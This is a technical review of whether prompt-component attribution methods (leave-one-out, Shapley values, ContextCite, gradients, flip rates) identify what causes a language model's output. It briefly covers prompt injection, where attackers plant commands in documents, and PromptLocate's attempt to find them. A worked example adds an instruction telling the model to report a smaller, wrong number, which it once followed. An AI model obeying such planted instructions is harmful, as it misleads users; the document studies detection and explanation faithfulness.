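# Do the prompt components an explanation ranks highest cause a language model's output? Evidence from prompt-perturbation experiments

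## What it means for part of a prompt to cause an output

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. When the output is a decision, such as a risk score or the choice of a financial adviser, people usually want to know which parts of the prompt caused it. A common kind of explanation ranks the parts of the prompt by importance, and readers tend to assume that the highest-ranked parts are the cause. Experimenters can test this assumption by changing a part of the prompt, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. What the test establishes depends on which of at least four meanings of "cause" is intended.

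### Components, attributions and rankings

A prompt component is a part of a prompt that an investigator treats as one unit, such as an instruction, a worked example, a document or one field of a client's record. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of the prompts inside real applications, distinguishes seven types of component, including the directive (what the user wants done), the output format and the constraints. Investigators choose where one component ends and the next begins, because nothing in the model fixes these boundaries. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides mathematics questions into sentences and multiple-choice questions into lines. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, splits them at headings, list items and discourse markers, then uses a second model to merge short fragments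 and divide run-on clauses. A coarse division and a fine one may give rather different results for the same prompt.

An attribution gives each component a score meant to measure how much it contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes one as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction. Sorting the scores gives a ranking. Some rankings are computed by a method that queries the model many times or uses its gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input). Others are self-reported, meaning that someone asks the model to list the parts of the prompt that influenced it most.

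Neither kind is automatically a statement about causes. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect as the change in a prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside, whereas most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference input, and these are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Each method also has to replace a missing feature with something, even if only a blank, and that choice determines what "absent" means. Two methods can easily disagree about which features rank highest. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

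People still use the highest-ranked components to decide where to look first. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) recommends debugging a prompt by finding the tokens that most strongly drive a wrong output and rewriting those segments. *Learning from Prompt itself* automates this by scoring every segment on the examples that the model got wrong and generating feedback on the top four. *PromptLocate* (2025) tests whether flagging the segments with the highest attribution scores can find injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker plants in a document for the model to obey. In its experiments, this located the planted text rather poorly, partly because the scores become less informative when the attack spoils the model's answer without getting the model to carry out the attacker's task.

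Wrong explanations matter more when people rely on them to oversee a model. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, discusses models that recommend advisers to clients or rate the risk of incoming prompts. An operator may use the three factors that such a model names to monitor the system, diagnose an error or decide when to escalate an output. If those factors are the wrong ones, the operator watches the wrong part of the input. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) warns of the same danger in healthcare, finance and law, where an explanation may be plausible, meaning convincing to a human reader, without being faithful. A faithful explanation agrees with what the model's output depends on.

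### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a model reads a client's profile and chooses an adviser, and an explanation of that choice ranks the client's age highest. What would it mean to say that the age caused the choice?

It might mean that a different age would have led to a different adviser. This is a claim of necessity. In the adviser experiment of Pawar and colleagues each profile has 18 fields, and to test one of them the experimenters replace its value with a very different valid value, leave the other 17 alone and run the model three times. Write $x$ for the original prompt, $y$ for the model's answer to it, and $x_{-c}$ for the prompt with component $c$ changed. The necessity score is the share of trials in which the answer is no longer $y$:

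$$N(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[M\left(x_{-c}^{(t)}\right)\neq y\right]$$

$M$ is the model's answer, $n$ is the number of valid trials, and the bracketed term is 1 when the answer differs and 0 otherwise. If the answer changes to a different adviser in two of three trials, the score is 0.67.

Or it might mean that the age alone would have been enough to produce the answer. To test this claim of sufficiency, we keep component $c$, remove the other changeable parts to get $x_{+c}$, and count how often the model still gives the original answer.

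$$S(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[M\left(x_{+c}^{(t)}\right)=y\right]$$

Pawar and colleagues mark the other 17 fields as unknown but keep the list of 13 candidate advisers, because without it the model would have nothing to choose from. A field tested "alone" is therefore always tested within some fixed context, and its score is relative to that context.

A component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. If the model must multiply two numbers, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If a prompt contains two requests that would each earn the highest risk rating, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, which is one reason why components that duplicate each other are hard to test. When Pawar and colleagues ranked the factors that the models had named, first by necessity and then by sufficiency, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 in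 the adviser task, depending on the model.

A weaker reading is that the age changed the probabilities of the possible answers, whether or not it changed the answer the model gave. Several attribution methods measure this. *PromptLocate* describes one that scores a feature by how much the likelihood of the output drops when the feature is removed, and another that scores it by the likelihood of the output when only that feature is present. The first is a probabilistic counterpart of necessity, and the second of sufficiency. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of a whole response given the prompt minus one token, which has to be calculated from next-token probabilities because models do not output it directly.

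An edit to a prompt can change a model's probabilities substantially without changing its answer. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to one adviser and 0.05 to the runner-up. An edit that changes these to 0.60 and 0.40 leaves the answer the same. If the probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49, however, moving just 0.02 from the preferred adviser to the runner-up reverses the answer. Whether editing a component changes the answer therefore depends both on the component and on the decision margin, which is the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the next one.

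The most ambitious reading is that the model used the age in a particular internal process, such as inferring a life stage and matching it to an adviser's speciality. This claim needs a different kind of evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The study found internal features for Dallas, then for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to Sacramento. Rewriting the prompt could not have shown that the model used an internal representation of the state. Replacing Dallas with a Californian city should also change the answer to Sacramento, but the same would happen in a model that had memorised a capital for every city and never represented a state.

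*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) to argue that a claim on one rung needs evidence from that rung. For instance, if an internal representation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, that association does not show that the layer computes refusal. Editing a prompt is a true intervention, and in this respect it is better evidence than a correlation, but it intervenes on the text, not on the model's internals. It provides direct evidence about necessity and sufficiency for the particular edit made, and also evidence about output probabilities if the model's provider reveals them or the experimenter can collect enough repeated samples to estimate them. If changing a component reliably changes the answer, the only conclusion this supports about the internal process is that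 information from that component reached the output by some route. Pawar and colleagues accordingly state that their scores do not recover the model's internal computations.

### Removal tests before prompts

Tests of this kind are older than today's language models. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an occlusion test in which experimenters covered one region of a photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output, to learn whether it was locating the object or using the background. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text. They erased single words and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and they also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal flipped the decision. Serrano and Smith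 (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also measured flips, but they examined attention weights, the numbers by which a network weighs the parts of its input and which many people read as an explanation. They set the largest weight to zero, did the same with a random one for comparison, and found that on four datasets neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of the texts. They suspected that the relevant signal was often spread over several sentences, any one of which would be enough. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales, the snippets of text that support a prediction. Comprehensiveness is $m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$, the fall in the probability of the predicted class $j$ when one takes the rationale $r$ out of the text $x$, and sufficiency is $m(x)_j-m(r)_j$, the fall when one keeps only the rationale. Both are differences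 in probability, not counts of flips. A good rationale has a low value on this sufficiency measure, whereas the sufficiency score $S(c)$ is high when a component suffices.

### A jigsaw puzzle with three parts removed

The flip rate is the share of trials in which the model's categorical answer after an edit differs from its answer to the original prompt. The necessity score above is a flip rate measured against a single original answer. When the model's answers vary from run to run, a single original answer is a shaky standard, and Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, sample both prompts $K$ times and compare every original answer $a_i$ with every edited answer $b_j$:

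$$F=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }a_i\neq b_j}{K^2}$$

If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$ before the edit and $q(a)$ after it, the expected value of the flip rate $F$ is $1-\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$. This can be above zero even when the edit has no effect. For example, if the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time on both prompts, the expected flip rate is 0.32.

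One of the paper's examples is easy to follow because it has no such variation. Kalinda and her mother are doing a jigsaw puzzle of 360 pieces. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother half as many, and the question is how many hours they will need. Together they place 6 pieces a minute, so the answer is 60 minutes, or 1 hour. Zeng and colleagues added an instruction at the end to give a smaller number even if the calculation suggests otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, answered 1 in all five samples, so it did not follow that instruction. They then removed each of three components in turn, with five new samples each time.

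| Component removed | Five answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and work rates | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Requirement to convert the answer to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The request for hours is the most important part of the prompt by flip rate. But when the experimenters separately asked the model which removal would change its number most, it answered that it was the instruction to give a smaller number. Models in general have only limited skill at predicting their own flips.

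The top row is odd because nobody can work out the answer without the number of pieces and the speed of the two workers, yet removing them changed only one answer in five. Zeng and colleagues explain that with no arithmetic left to do, the model falls back on a small, generic number of hours, which happens to match the correct answer. The model may instead have seen the puzzle and its solution in training, since the puzzle comes from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. Five samples are too few to rule this out. Under either explanation, the low flip rate is not evidence that the model ignored the numbers when it had them. A different edit to the same component would probably have given the opposite result. If 360 pieces were changed to 1,080, the correct answer would become 3 hours, so a model that does the sum should change its answer every time.

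The flip rate of 1.00 also needs careful interpretation. Four of the five new answers were 60, the number of minutes in the original hour. The model reported the same duration in a different unit, but a comparison of bare numbers counts that as a flip.

Removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed nothing because the model was not following it. But the remaining answer in the middle row is 30, and Zeng and colleagues note that the model did follow the instruction there. An instruction with a flip rate of zero in the full prompt apparently had an effect once another component was removed.

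## How prompt components are scored and ranked

The effect of removing a component can depend on which other components are present, as the jigsaw prompt suggests, and scoring methods differ mainly in which combinations they try. Most compute the probability of the model's original response under each edited prompt instead of counting how often the response flips.

### Removing one component at a time

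The simplest score is leave-one-out: remove one component from the full prompt and record how much the output measure changes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it for a response $R$, a query $Q$ and a context $C$ divided into pieces $s_i$, such as sentences or paragraphs:

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

A score of 0.69 means that removing the piece halved the probability of the response, and a negative score means that removing it made the response more likely. Scoring $n$ pieces takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each removal.

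The formula needs the probabilities of the response's tokens, which not every provider reveals. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks one token of the prompt at a time and offers three ways to measure the effect. PerbLog averages the drop in log-probability over the tokens of the original output. PerbSim turns each whole output, old and new, into a vector that represents its meaning, and takes one minus the similarity of the two vectors. PerbDis takes one minus the share of the new output's tokens that also occur in the old one. The three measures can score the same edit very differently. If "the answer is yes" becomes "the answer is no", PerbDis gives only 0.25 because three of the four words are unchanged, even though the decision has reversed.

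PerbLog has a different problem when the provider reveals only some of the probabilities. GPT-3.5 returned just the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and Dong and colleagues entered a log-probability of zero wherever the original output token was not among them. A log-probability of zero means a probability of one, so the rule, taken literally, treats a token that has become very unlikely as certain. This lowers the score of the prompt token responsible for the change. PerbLog did poorly on GPT-3.5, and Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited access to probabilities.

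Instead of deleting a token, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages the probability of the response over every token that could stand in its place, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt. The token's score is the log of the response's original probability divided by this average. If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, its score will be near zero, because the original prompt accounts for almost all of the average. Deleting that token might still change the model's output considerably.

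### Trying many combinations

Suppose a prompt has two components, A and B, and the probability of the original answer is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Measured as a difference in probability, the leave-one-out score is $0.9-0.3=0.6$ for A and $0.9-0.5=0.4$ for B. These scores add up to 1.0, but the two components together raise the probability by only 0.8. A adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when B is present, so 0.2 of the effect comes from an interaction that requires both, and the leave-one-out scores count this interaction twice.

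The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. Imagine adding the components in a random order and noting how much the output measure rises when component $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the usual formula, where $X$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is the output measure when only those in $S$ are present:

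$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two components, each order has probability one half, so A gets $(0.4+0.6)/2=0.5$ and B gets $(0.2+0.4)/2=0.3$. The scores now sum to 0.8, as they should, and the two components share the interaction equally.

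Both methods rank A first here, but their scores measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a component from the prompt the model received, while the Shapley value averages the component's effect over all combinations of the other components, most of which nobody sent. In a prompt with ten components, the leave-one-out comparison is one of 512 that enter a component's Shapley value, and it has a weight of one tenth. Leave-one-out is better suited to an operator who wants to know whether a particular answer depended on a particular component. But if several components could each have had the same effect, it can miss all of them, and the two methods may disagree sharply.

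Shapley values are popular partly because they satisfy several axioms. Efficiency means the scores sum to the difference between $v$ for the full prompt and $v$ for the empty one. Symmetry means two components with the same effect in every combination get the same score. The null-player axiom means a component with no effect in any combination gets zero. The proofs assume $v(S)$ is a fixed number, but a language model that samples its answers may give a different value each time.

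Naudot and colleagues show that efficiency is the axiom that fails. In the example, $v(\{A\})$ is added in A's score and subtracted in B's, so it normally cancels in the total. Suppose the experimenters run the prompt with A alone twice, and get 0.5 when calculating A's score and 0.4 when calculating B's. B's score rises to 0.35 and the total becomes 0.85, although the full prompt's value is still only 0.8 above the empty prompt's.

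In their analysis, symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold, but only with respect to measured effects. For example, if all of a component's measured effects are zero, its score is zero. With random sampling, a component that does nothing will usually show some small measured effects, so its score will rarely be exactly zero. A reader therefore cannot tell from the axioms whether a low score is noise.

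One remedy is to run each combination once and reuse the stored result wherever the formula needs it. This restores all three axioms and saves many calls, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. The scores are exact for one set of draws, which may not be typical. Averaging several draws per combination makes the scores more stable, though the total will still be slightly wrong unless the formula uses the same averages throughout.

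Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid trying every combination by fitting a simple model to a random sample of them. Their components are usually the sentences of a document that accompanies a question. In each trial they keep every sentence with a probability of one half, delete the others and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. They then fit

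$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

and use the weights $w_i$ as scores. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, whereas a linear model of the probability itself could predict values below 0 or above 1. For A and B, an ordinary regression on all four combinations would give weights of about 2.62 and 1.77, so the ranking is again the same, but on another scale.

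The fitting procedure is LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits responses that depend on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common even in long contexts. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, they scored 98 sentences with only 32 trials. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens. A weight of zero does not prove that a component has no effect, because the penalty also eliminates small real effects.

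Sarpong and Commey note that certain weighted linear regressions compute exactly the Shapley value, so ContextCite's method differs from Shapley values in how it weights combinations of sentences. Shapley values give each size of combination the same total weight, whereas ContextCite gives each individual combination the same weight. Most combinations include about half of the sentences, so with 98 sentences, nearly all of ContextCite's trials will include between 34 and 64. Its scores therefore describe a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing.

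All of these scores concern which parts of the prompt contributed to a response, and those parts may not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a sentence and so makes a false statement. The misread sentence should get a high score because it led to the false statement, even though it doesn't support that statement.

### The cost in model calls

The number of runs required limits which methods people can use. The adviser profile described earlier has 18 fields, and scoring them with one draw per combination would take a separate call for each combination of fields.

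| Method | Calls for $n$ components | Calls for 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 19 |
| Shapley, with stored results | $2^n$ | 262,144 |
| Shapley, with a new run each time | $n\,2^n$ | 4,718,592 |
| Shapley within a sliding window of $w=3$ | $2^w(n-w+1)$ | 128 |
| Linear model on random removals | Chosen by the user | 32, for example |

The sliding window, a compromise from Naudot and colleagues, computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring components while keeping everything outside the window, then moves along by one component and averages the results. It breaks efficiency, and it breaks symmetry because two components that play the same role can get different scores depending on their position. Naudot and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and measured how similar each answer was to the answer for the full list. The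 sliding window's agreement with the standard Shapley calculation varied more than that of stored Shapley values, but less than that of leave-one-out scores.

Leave-one-out takes little computation in this table, but much more for a long document with hundreds of sentences. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing work already done for the part of the prompt before the removed piece, by removing whole paragraphs first and examining only the promising ones, and by substituting a smaller model. Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion both scored the larger model's response, their scores correlated at 0.94. The smaller model's ranking still reflects what affects the smaller model, so someone investigating a particular decision should rescore at least the top components on the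 model that made it. Liu and colleagues tested this variant too.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes fewer model calls by using earlier results to choose which combinations of segments to test. The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights of all segments. In each round, it draws one set of weights, keeps only the segments with positive weights, measures the average log-probability of the original response and updates the distribution. It therefore includes segments that appear helpful in the same test more often, while still sometimes testing uncertain ones.

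With 40 calls per example on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, removing the segment that the bandit method ranked first lowered the log-probability by 0.521. The drop was 0.475 for an approximation of Shapley values, 0.429 for ContextCite and 0.024 for a random segment. On news summaries, the bandit method and the Shapley approximation performed almost equally. Pan and colleagues report using up to 30 per cent fewer calls, but acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution and that broader sampling may do better when calls are plentiful.

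*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical reduction. It replaces the choice between keeping and removing a token with a scale from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed), implemented by gradually masking the model's attention to the token. The output is then a smooth function of the tokens' values on this scale, so its derivatives can be used to estimate the effect of fully suppressing any one token. Ordinary backpropagation gives the slope for every token at once. To capture the curvature, the algorithm also measures how these slopes change along random directions. It directly evaluates the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

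The method takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that the higher-order terms in the expansion shrink fast enough, and the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with that. Each evaluation involves derivatives, so it takes more compute than an ordinary run. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the effect of masking a token, which may differ from that of deleting it from the text.

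### Gradients are not removals

Gradients require an input that can change by tiny amounts. Tokens are discrete, but a model first converts each one into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it is possible to compute the slope of the output with respect to those numbers. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses such scores to find influential tokens, describes three versions. The plain gradient takes the slope at the actual prompt. SmoothGrad averages the slope over several slightly noisy copies of the prompt. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual input $x$, and adds up the slopes on the way:

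$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by summing over a finite number of steps. Each token's embedding has many numbers, so the program must also combine their scores into one score for the token, for instance by adding them or by taking the overall size of the gradient. The size has no sign, so it cannot show whether the token made the response more or less likely.

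Gradients are fast to compute because one backward pass through the network gives a slope for every token, however long the prompt is. But a token's slope may not match the effect of removing it. If the original answer has a probability of 0.99, its log-probability can barely rise and the gradient can be close to zero, even though deleting a component might lower the probability to 0.2. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem, called saturation, by averaging gradients along the whole path from a baseline input to the actual prompt.

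In the example with A and B, whether gradients give the right answer depends on how the probability changes between absent and present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the probability is $0.1+0.4a+0.2b+0.2ab$. At the full prompt the slopes are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the Shapley values. But the values between 0 and 1 correspond to partly present words, which no user could type. Many other functions match the four measured probabilities and differ at these intermediate values, and the gradient scores would change with them.

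The two families of scores differ in how directly they support causal claims. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are differences, or averages of differences, in the model's output when parts of the prompt are removed. They therefore measure the effects of interventions, but only for the chosen kind of removal and output measure. The weights of a linear model are estimated from such interventions, so they also depend on the model's fit. Gradient scores are computed from the unedited prompt or from a path of artificial inputs. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, but a token's score need not equal the effect of removing that token. Showing that a component with a high gradient score changed the output therefore requires removing or replacing it and checking the result.

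*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) makes that comparison for two recent models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It plots Integrated Gradients scores against the measured effects of ablating tokens. The correlation was lower when the analysis included every token. The suggested reason is that most tokens have scores close to zero, where noise dominates. If so, a gradient ranking may be more reliable at the top than lower down.

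Each output token has its own gradients, so scoring the prompt for a response of many tokens requires combining them. Dong and colleagues compute Integrated Gradients for five output tokens and average the results. Their AggEqu variant uses evenly spaced tokens and weights them equally, while AggConf uses the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability and weights them by that probability. After the first output token, the model's input also includes its own earlier output, which receives part of the credit. They discard that part and rescale the rest. For the prompt "info about US basketball team", the model's first output word, "referred", received 0.14 of the credit for the second, and removing it raised the score of "info" from 0.16 to 0.19.

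The rescaling ignores the prompt's indirect influence through the word "referred". Confidence is also a doubtful guide, because a model may give a very high probability to a token that grammar demands but only slightly favor the one token that names its decision. For a categorical answer, scoring that token alone seems better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that noise can accumulate over successive output tokens and that different gradient methods produce quite different score distributions.

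Generating 30 tokens on Llama-2 took 2.05 seconds, while AggEqu took 3.84 seconds and AggConf took 3.95. Masking requires one run per prompt token, but Dong and colleagues kept the time to about 7 seconds for a 50-token prompt by processing several masked prompts at once. The methods sometimes disagreed. When the prompt asked for the capitals of four countries, the masking methods ranked "capital" among the most important words, but the gradient methods did not.

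### Adding token scores favours long components

Many methods score tokens, but users want to know about instructions, examples or documents. Dong and colleagues score a component by adding up the scores of its tokens. This gives long components an advantage that may be unrelated to their effect on the output.

Their own test prompt, for example, consists of a sentence from a film review and a 17-word instruction to label the sentiment as positive or negative. Suppose the review has five words, one of which decides the label and scores 0.20, and masking any other word in the prompt changes the output's wording slightly and scores 0.02. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) The review then gets $0.20+4\times0.02=0.28$ and the instruction gets $17\times0.02=0.34$, so the instruction ranks first even though no word in it matters much. In PerbSim and PerbDis, this noise can only accumulate,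 because a changed output never produces a negative score. If scores can be positive or negative, random errors partly cancel, but a long component still has more of them.

Dividing by the number of tokens would give 0.056 for the review and 0.02 for the instruction. But averaging understates the importance of a long document with one crucial sentence, because the other tokens dilute that sentence's score. Taking the highest token score, as Dong and colleagues do in another experiment, avoids the dilution but relies on a single noisy number and misses effects spread over many words. The most direct solution is to remove the whole component and measure the effect.

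In some conditions, adding the scores of individual components approximates the effect of removing them together. Liu and colleagues summed the leave-one-out scores of a paragraph's sentences and compared the sum with the effect of removing the entire paragraph. The correlation was 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA. Their scores can be positive or negative, and the contexts in HotpotQA contain many irrelevant paragraphs, for which both the sum and the effect of removal should be near zero. The agreement would be worse if a paragraph gave the same fact twice, because removing either sentence alone would change little. A high correlation across paragraphs also does not mean that every sum is accurate.

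### Preferences for words and positions

Bias in the scoring method can also distort a ranking. In a small user study by Dong and colleagues, one developer complained that the tool overweighted words such as "positive" and "negative" in the question. The complaint may be unfair, since the model needs those words to identify the allowed labels. Testing a method for bias requires a case where no word or position deserves a high score.

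In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) constructed such cases by training two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One set of sequences contained only full stops and commas. Since there was nothing to learn, the classifiers performed at about chance. For each test sequence, they recorded which token an attribution method ranked first, repeating this with ten versions of each classifier that had different random seeds. A method with no positional bias should rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often. The table shows the distance from that even distribution for the sequences of full stops and commas, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum).

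| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partition SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME (linear model on random removals) | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient overwhelmingly ranked tokens at the start of the sequence highest. Integrated Gradients' rankings were more even across positions, but it tended to rank full stops above commas. Across the datasets, rankings for ModernBERT tended to depend less on a token's position, and more on which token it was, than rankings for BERT.

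Some of this may come from the classifiers. A network that has learned nothing useful can still be more sensitive to its first token, because of its earlier training or its random starting weights, and a faithful method should then score that token higher. But Kamp and colleagues applied all six methods to the same classifiers and got different distributions, so the classifiers cannot be the only source. The two ERASER measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were close to zero for every method and did not distinguish the plain gradient from the others.

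Another test used classifiers that had learned a real task almost perfectly: deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same kind, and every set of three was presented in all six orders. If one sentence dominates regardless of order, the top-ranked token should fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. On BERT, it fell in the last sentence slightly more than a third of the time. On ModernBERT, for texts that described causes, the distance from an even distribution was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

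BERT and ModernBERT are small classifiers, so these numbers are weak evidence of how large the preferences would be in a model that generates text. The shuffling test can also be used on prompts, but the results are harder to interpret. If an instruction moves up the ranking when it moves to the top of the prompt, the scoring method may favour early text, or the model may give early instructions more weight. Removing the instruction from both versions of the prompt and comparing the outputs can help distinguish these explanations.

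## Changing the components that a computed ranking puts first

If a computed ranking is right, changing the highest-ranked components should alter the output more than changing the lowest-ranked ones or a random selection. Dong and colleagues tested this in 2024 on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which are now several generations old. They counted how often the output flipped, whereas most later tests measure changes in probability.

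### Random words in place of the top words

Each prompt consisted of a query and an instruction to label it positive or negative. The queries were sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Dong and colleagues took four steps for each prompt.

1. They scored each word with one of their methods and added up the scores of the query and of the instruction.
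2. They selected the component with the higher total.
3. In the treatment arm, they replaced the top x per cent of the words in that component with random words. In the control arm, they replaced the bottom x per cent of the words in the same component.
4. They ran the edited prompt and checked whether the label had changed.

They set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, averaged five runs, and left out prompts for which the model had originally given neither label. They do not give the value of x. The table shows the flip rates. The two gradient methods, AggConf and AggEqu, need access to the model's internals, so they could not be used on GPT-3.5.

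| Method | Llama-2, top words | Llama-2, bottom words | GPT-3.5, top words | GPT-3.5, bottom words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerbSim | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| PerbLog | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| PerbDis | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| AggConf | 0.68 | 0.32 | – | – |
| AggEqu | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | – |

In all eight comparisons, replacing the top words flipped more labels than replacing the supposedly unimportant words. The gap between the two flip rates was largest on both models for PerbSim, which scores a word by how much the output's meaning changes without it. Replacing PerbSim's top words flipped labels at nearly the same rate on both models, but the gap was 0.39 on Llama-2 and 0.62 on GPT-3.5 because Llama-2 changed its label much more often when the supposedly unimportant words were replaced.

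Llama-2's output may be sensitive to changes in unimportant words, or the methods may have ranked some important words low. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Dong and colleagues gave PerbLog access to more of Llama-2's token probabilities, the control flip rate fell while the treatment flip rate hardly rose. The additional probabilities apparently helped PerbLog identify which words did not matter.

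Two features of the design probably widen the gap. First, the comparison is with the lowest-ranked words, which should be the least important in the component, rather than with a random selection. Second, Dong and colleagues required the edited prompt's similarity to the original to be below 0.7, in case a random word meant the same as the word it replaced, but they describe this check only for the treatment arm. If the control edits did not have to pass it, they may have been milder.

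### Testing the order of the components

Both arms edit the top-ranked component, so the flip rates show that the method can rank the words within that component, but not that it was right to rank that component above the other one.

To see why, suppose a method ranks the instruction above the query in each of 200 prompts. Replacing the instruction's top words flips 136 labels and replacing its bottom words flips 58, which match PerbSim's rates on Llama-2. Now suppose replacing the same number of top words in the query would have flipped 170. The query would then have the larger effect overall, yet the method would still pass the test with the published figures. This could realistically happen because Dong and colleagues add up word scores, which favours long components.

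The experiment lacks a comparison that edits the lower-scoring component. For this comparison, the experimenters would replace the same number of top words in that component of the same prompt, under the same similarity limit. The ranking gains support if only the edit to the higher-scoring component flips the label in more prompts than only the edit to the lower-scoring one does. Prompts in which both edits flip the label, or neither does, don't help to order the two components.

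Replacing each component whole would be more direct, but a prompt without an instruction will rarely produce either label, so the instruction would almost always rank first. The published flip rates have a milder version of this problem. They pool prompts in which the instruction ranked first with prompts in which the query did, and a flip may mean something different in each. Replacing "dull" in a review can reverse the sentiment the model is supposed to detect, while replacing "NEGATIVE" in the instruction removes one of the permitted answers. Dong and colleagues count any change of outcome as a flip.

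### A suffix that asks for a short answer

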